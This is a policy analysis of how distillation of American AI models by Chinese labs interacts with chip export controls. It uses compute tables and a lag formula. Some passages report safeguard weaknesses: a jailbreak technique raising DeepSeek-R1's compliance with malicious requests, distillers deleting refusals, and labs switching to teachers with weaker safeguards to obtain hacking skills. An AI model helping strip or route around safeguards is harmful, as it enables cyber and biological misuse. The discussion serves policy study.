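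The companies' technical reports are useful mainly for what outsiders can reproduce. In its V4 report, DeepSeek says it did its own pre-training and merged its own specialist models, but it could have done both and still used examples from other companies' models elsewhere in the training. For V4, Kimi K3 and GLM 5, the most informative disclosure would be the model's scores after each training stage and the source of the fine-tuning examples, including any from outside suppliers. DeepSeek published stage-by-stage scores for R1. Most of the gain on the AIME math exam came in the first fine-tuning stage, so if the examples for that stage had come from o1 instead of R1-Zero, distillation would have explained much of the gain.

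## What distillation does to chip export controls

American export controls are meant to weaken Chinese companies' models by limiting the chips those companies can buy. Distillation lets the companies benefit from chips they don't own. Anthropic treats this as a reason to tighten the controls, although it can look like proof that they don't work.

### Two readings of the same evidence

Those who argue that distillation defeats chip export controls point out that an American company spends billions of dollars on chips to produce a model, then sells the model's answers to anyone who can open an account. A Chinese company can collect those answers without repeating the failed experiments behind them, so it gains advanced abilities without bearing the compute costs, Just Security argues. American chips also generate the answers, which CNAS says leaves the Chinese company's own chips free for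 other work. If that company then releases its model's parameters, every other Chinese developer can distill the model in turn. A distilled model can also be small, and TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* stresses that it can run on modest local hardware, which controls on the most advanced chips do little to keep out of China.

In its February post, Anthropic wrote that distillation undermines export controls by letting foreign laboratories catch up. But it also argued that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so a shortage of them limits distillation as well as ordinary training. In its view, much of China's progress came from American models, and people who credit that progress to clever engineering wrongly conclude that the controls have failed.

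In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman liken this mistake to the "missile gap" of the Cold War. Officials in Washington thought Moscow was ahead in long-range missiles, which was untrue, and they made poor plans because of it. Wildeford and Bearman also concede that nobody knows how much ability distillation transfers.

### What a developer needs chips for

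A developer uses chips for several purposes, and a teacher model's answers help much more with some than with others. Both cases miss this because they treat compute as one thing. The table gives rough estimates of the compute a Chinese company would need if it built a model the size of Inkling, which the American start-up Thinking Machines released in July 2026. According to Raschka, Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token.

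| Use | Operations | Time on 10,000 Nvidia H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 33 trillion tokens | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 23 days |
| Fine-tuning on 300 billion tokens of a teacher's answers | 7.4 × 10²² | 5 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens | 4.9 × 10²³ | 34 hours |
| Experiments and unreleased models | 3.0 to 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 3 to 6 months |
| Serving users a trillion tokens a day for a year | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3 months |

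The estimates use the usual six operations per active parameter for each training token and two for each generated token. They assume that a processor completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum. Processors are less efficient at generating text, so reinforcement learning and serving would take several times longer than the table shows. The figure for experiments is the roughest. It assumes that final training runs take the same share of compute as they took of research spending at MiniMax and Zhipu, 23 and 12 percent respectively.

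A teacher model's answers barely reduce the compute needed for pre-training, except by letting a developer use a smaller or less thoroughly trained base model. The answers can give the student model a better start in reinforcement learning, but the student's millions of attempts still run on the developer's chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes in *AI Distillation Attacks* that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning at all.

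Distillation could save the most compute on experiments, since a company that can copy a good result has less need to search for one. But the evidence so far suggests that developers still need much of that compute. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu, both of which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. An answer from Claude shows what a good response looks like but not how Anthropic trained a model to write it, so the developer still has to find out which training tasks, mixtures of data and model designs work.

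Distillation can reduce the compute needed to serve users if a small student is good enough to replace a large model. The argument about modest hardware is strongest here. A military laboratory that wants to sort intercepted messages could run a 7-billion-parameter student on a single processor, and no realistic chip control would stop it. The saving is much smaller for a general assistant or a programming agent, because small students lose more of the teacher's ability on such work. Chan describes another way to save compute, quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits. Moonshot built its Kimi-K2-Thinking model to use only 4 bits per parameter, without needing a teacher's answers to do so.

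The estimate for fine-tuning weakens Anthropic's claim that distillation at scale takes advanced chips. A company needs no AI chips of its own to send requests to Claude, and a large cluster could train on 300 billion tokens of answers in a few hours. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, says more cautiously that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the compute available to train it. Export controls can do little to limit the copying, but they do limit everything else a company has to do to turn copied answers into a leading model and sell it.

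Chinese executives seem to agree that access to chips matters. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter controls, quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who calls the effect of obtaining restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These remarks are useful because the speakers have no interest in defending American policy, though executives who want more chips may exaggerate the shortage.

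### API access as access to American chips

When Alibaba sends Claude a request, Anthropic's hardware computes the answer, so API access is a way of using American chips without importing them. In operations, though, the amount is small. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but suppose that Claude uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At the upper estimate of 3.8 trillion tokens for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, Claude would have performed

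2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (3.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²³ operations.

That is less than a tenth of the pre-training compute in the table, and the same 10,000 processors could do it in about two days. The figure is probably too high, because most of those tokens were repeated text that a provider can store instead of processing again. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a single Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s.

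A model's answers are valuable because of the compute used to train it. A limit on how much Chinese companies can query American models would therefore make little difference if it were based on the number of operations, as a limit on rented chips might be. A few billion well-chosen tokens can be worth much more to a developer than the processor time used to generate them.

### A simple model of the lag

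A rough formula illustrates how chips and distillation might combine, though it isn't a forecast. Let G be the compute gap, the ratio of the leaders' compute to the follower's, and let m be the compute multiplier the follower gets from distillation. The leaders' effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows g-fold a year.

Today the follower's effective compute is m/G of the leaders'. Going back L months, the leaders' own effective compute was g^(−L/12) of what it is now. Setting the two equal and solving for L gives the lag:

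L = 12 × ln(G/m) / ln(g)

With G = 10 and g = 10, the follower is 12 months behind without distillation. If distillation makes its compute three times as effective, the lag falls to 12 × ln(3.33) / ln(10), or about 6 months.

The formula assumes that ability depends only on effective compute, that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leaders', and that both have equally good methods apart from distillation. It also assumes that the multiplier applies to all of the follower's compute, which overstates the benefit of distillation because a teacher model hardly reduces the compute needed for pre-training.

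The inputs are uncertain too. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so the gap for each was larger than 10. Alibaba's gap may be much smaller. It plans to invest about $1.5 billion a month in AI, while Anthropic spent $3.3 billion a month on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That suggests a gap of about 2, although Alibaba's investment also pays for data centers that serve its cloud customers, and the controls keep it from buying the best chips.

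Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If better methods also triple what developers can do with each operation each year, effective compute grows 8- to 12-fold annually. At those rates, a gap of 10 and a multiplier of 3 give a lag of six to seven months.

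The table varies the inputs more widely. The multiplier of 6 is Epoch AI's upper bound from Olmo 3.

| Assumptions | No distillation | m = 3 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 10, g = 10 | 12.0 months | 6.3 months | 2.7 months |
| G = 20, g = 10 | 15.6 months | 9.9 months | 6.3 months |
| G = 3, g = 10 | 5.7 months | 0 | below 0 |
| G = 10, g = 4 | 19.9 months | 10.4 months | 4.4 months |

The formula stops being useful when the lag falls below zero, which would mean that the follower had overtaken its teachers. Even a very efficient distiller has to wait for a teacher's release, collect answers and train on them. Epoch AI gives three months as an example length for a training run, and the leaders keep improving during that time.

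Measured lags in general ability run from about three to ten months, and a multiplier of 3 gives a lag in the middle of that range. This doesn't confirm the multiplier, because a company with a gap of only 3 would be about six months behind without distilling anything. If G and g are both 10, a three-month lag implies a multiplier of 5.6 and a ten-month lag implies 1.5. These multipliers would also include any other advantage the follower has, such as unusually efficient engineering.

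### Whether distillation weakens the controls

In this model, distillation shortens the follower's lag by several months but does not change the effect of restricting chips. Doubling the compute gap always adds 12 × ln(2) / ln(10), or 3.6, months to the lag, whatever the multiplier. This contradicts the claim that distillation makes chip controls pointless, but it does not support Anthropic's claim that distillation strengthens the reason for them.

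Anthropic could be right if the multiplier shrinks as the gap grows. A company with far fewer chips has to train a much smaller student, which can learn less from its teacher. It's also plausible that the multiplier grows with the gap, because a company that can't buy chips has more reason to become good at distillation. There isn't enough evidence to say which effect is larger.

The formula does support the warning about a missile gap. An observer who sees a six-month lag and knows nothing about distillation would conclude that Chinese companies have about 30 percent of the leaders' effective compute, when they have only 10 percent of the chips. The observer would underestimate how much the controls had held those companies back. But this matters for policy only if the United States can reduce distillation, because otherwise Chinese models will remain six months behind.

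The compute gap may change considerably. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output of computing power is 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 but will be only 11 times as large in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplied together, these figures put Huawei at about half a percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028. The two analyses disagree about the size of the gap and whether it is growing, but in both, Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. Chinese developers also smuggle foreign chips and rent them abroad, so the gap in the compute they can use is much smaller than the gap in chip output.

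Anthropic says that if the United States stops both distillation and the evasion of chip controls, it may be possible to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year (g = 10) and there is no distillation, a lead of that length requires 10 to 100 times as much compute. One study cited in the paper estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened its restrictions. That gives a lead of just over 12 months, at the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require slower growth in effective compute or a compute gap about nine times as large.

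ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the paper for being unduly confident in its opinions and unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The criticism is fair about the upper end of the range. The claim that compute matters a lot has better support, including from Epoch AI, which thinks distillation and other efficiency gains probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

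### Models that distillers cannot query

A distiller can't copy a model that its developer has not released. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and neither it nor its successor Mythos 5 is available to the public. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distill either model, while it attributed roughly 190 million exchanges with its public models to five Chinese companies. This doesn't prove that restricted access would stop a determined attempt, since a partner's employee or a stolen password could provide a way in. But collecting millions of answers through a few closely watched accounts would be much harder than collecting them through a reseller.

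If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a model that its developer holds back for six months has about three times the effective compute of the best model a distiller can use. A company that relied entirely on distillation would be at least nine months behind the leaders' internal models, with six months due to the release delay and three to its own training. Published lags leave out the release delay because they compare models that outsiders can test. A Chinese model that is four months behind the best public model could be ten months behind the best private one.

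Holding back a model costs its developer revenue, and the public loses the use of it. Partners with access can still benefit. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A small software company outside such a program doesn't get this help, even though its products may have just as many bugs.

Governments can restrict models too. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was disabling access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the American government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not an American national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic called the order an export controls directive and that the government has not published it, so it is unclear whether distillation was the reason. Washington can therefore treat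 a model somewhat like a controlled chip, although its ordinary export rules do not cover answers sent through an API. Such an order can also be blunt, since this one applied to non-Americans but led Anthropic to disable both models. Anthropic had a new version of Fable on sale by September.

### Second-hand distillation

Once a distilled model's parameters are public, other developers can learn from it without querying the original teacher. They can also see its full output probabilities, which makes on-policy distillation possible. So even if an American company bans every account belonging to one Chinese laboratory, that laboratory can still reduce some of the company's advantage by learning from an open model that another laboratory distilled from the company's model.

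American developers learn from Chinese models in the same way. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, so Inkling may have picked up some of Claude's abilities through Kimi, though nobody has published evidence of this. Raschka notes that Thinking Machines used the Kimi data only to start Inkling's later training. Most of the compute for that stage went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. Learning from Kimi took relatively little compute, but Thinking Machines still needed a lot of chips to produce a competitive model.

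Second-hand copying has a limit, because a model can pass on only what it has learned. Each generation probably loses something, especially rare facts. Second-hand copying helps trailing developers catch up with the best open model far more than it helps the best open model catch up with Claude. It may also decline, since Anthropic's paper says Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private.

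For countries with hardly any chips, open models weaken the controls much more than distillation does. Anyone who downloads an open model gets the results of its pre-training, the stage that distillation does least to shorten. Wildeford and Bearman cite a study by the think tank CSIS that found Russian military developers are adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other open models for use in Ukraine. Sanctions keep Russia from developing leading models of its own, but it can download open ones instead. Distillation adds to the problem by making the downloaded models better than their developers could have made them without it.

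### Whether a borrowed start compounds

In the formula, distillation multiplies a follower's compute once. Wildeford and Bearman think the benefit could grow, because models now help to build their successors. A company that gets a good programming agent through distillation can use it to write training software, generate data and run tests, and so develop its next model faster. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude directly to help build tasks for reinforcement learning and to research new model designs. This depends on the same access as distillation, though it isn't distillation. According to CNAS, MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

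Faster research would shrink the lag slowly at first. If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year and a borrowed agent raises the follower's growth to elevenfold, the lag shrinks by only 12 × ln(1.1) / ln(10) months, or about half a month, each year. It would shrink much faster if AI came to do most of the research.

The leaders benefit from the same process, probably more than followers do. They have better models, some of them unavailable to anyone else, and enough chips to run many more copies. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in ability even if the compute gap stays the same. If a follower's effective compute grew eightfold a year while the leaders' grew tenfold, the lag would lengthen by more than a month each year. Distillation can give a company a better model for automating research, but the company still needs chips to run the experiments that model proposes.

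### Dangerous abilities without the safeguards

For some abilities, whether a developer can obtain them at all matters more than how long the lag is. Anthropic reports that distilling a leading model can help a developer obtain dangerous abilities in biology or cyberattacks even when the exchanges used for training contain little about either subject. Its explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. A student model that has learned from programming sessions to track down errors step by step can use the same method to look for security flaws.

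This would limit what an American company can achieve by blocking dangerous questions, because a model could still learn much of the skill from answers to harmless ones. The finding is plausible, given how well reasoning transfers in published experiments, but Anthropic has not said how large the effect is. Biology may also depend more on specialized facts, which distillation transfers less well.

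Anthropic adds that its safeguards do not transfer. Some, such as the classifiers that block requests and the checks on customers' identities, are separate from Claude, so a student model could not learn them from Claude's answers. The student could in principle learn Claude's own refusals, but a distiller who asks about math and software will see few of them and can delete those. The student's developer then has to build its own safeguards or release the model without them.

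Chinese models often have weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology. Anthropic's paper cites a finding by the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Neither result shows that distillation was the cause, since a company can train any model to refuse, distilled or not, and anyone can retrain an open model to stop refusing.

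The lag in cybersecurity is short enough to matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading closed ones. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for two earlier models, using different tests. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 per attack. It did this for six releases.

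A delay still has value. If a closed model can find a kind of flaw in April and open models can't find it until October, software companies have about six months to fix their products. That time helps them more if they can use the closed model during it. Chip controls might lengthen the delay, but they can't do much once the open model's parameters are public, because an attacker needs far fewer chips to run a model than its maker needed to train it.

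American companies might also respond by taking more risks. Some decide whether to release a model based on how much danger it adds to what is already available. Wildeford and Bearman point out that a capable Chinese model with few safeguards reduces the danger a new American model would add, which makes it easier to justify releasing a riskier one.

### Restricting chips, models or both

The table uses the same formula to compare the policies roughly. It assumes g is 10 and the follower starts with a compute gap of 10 and a multiplier of 3. The size of each policy's effect is invented.

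| Policy | G | m | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 3 | 6.3 months |
| Allow more chip exports | 5 | 3 | 2.7 months |
| Tighten chip controls | 20 | 3 | 9.9 months |
| Halve the benefit of distillation | 10 | 1.5 | 9.9 months |
| Tighten chip controls and halve the benefit of distillation | 20 | 1.5 | 13.5 months |
| Allow more chip exports but stop distillation completely | 5 | 1 | 8.4 months |

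Doubling the chip gap and halving the multiplier have the same effect on the lag, but doubling the chip gap is easier. Chips are physical goods made by a few companies, so a government can count them, although smuggling and foreign data centers make that harder. Model answers are text, which people can copy for free. Uren doubts that the United States can dismantle the trade in these answers, and the summer 2026 campaigns support that doubt.

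Chip controls also restrict everything a company does with compute, including running experiments and serving users, whether or not it distills anything. Their main drawbacks are lost sales for American chipmakers and a stronger incentive for China to replace them. Anthropic's paper argues that China shows little sign of catching up in chips, and that Beijing launched its major semiconductor programs years before the controls. The controls also take effect slowly, because companies keep the chips they already have.

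Loosening the controls could have large effects quickly. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so three million of them would have about 37 times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Inner Mongolia data center. Under the assumptions in the table, a government that doubled China's compute by allowing such exports would lose as much of its lead as it could gain by halving the benefit of distillation.

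Restrictions on model access can take effect immediately, and they work best against companies that depend on a steady supply of new answers. They don't affect the answers a company has already collected or its chips. Much of the burden falls on honest customers, who face identity checks, mistaken bans and less informative answers. If American companies stopped selling their best models abroad, they would lose revenue that pays for their own chips, and foreign customers would have more reason to use Chinese models.

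Each policy would close some of the gaps in the other. A laboratory that loses access to Claude would have to generate more of its training data on its own chips, while tighter controls made those chips scarcer. It could still use open models as teachers, so the combined effect would probably be less than 13.5 months. The drawbacks of the two policies would also add up, and China could retaliate against either one.

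A narrower restriction may be a better trade-off where the main concern is dangerous abilities. Zhipu gave up distilling Fable's hacking skills because of safeguards specific to hacking, while Fable remained on sale for ordinary work. Zhipu then turned to models with weaker safeguards, so this approach works only if every company with a comparable model adopts it.
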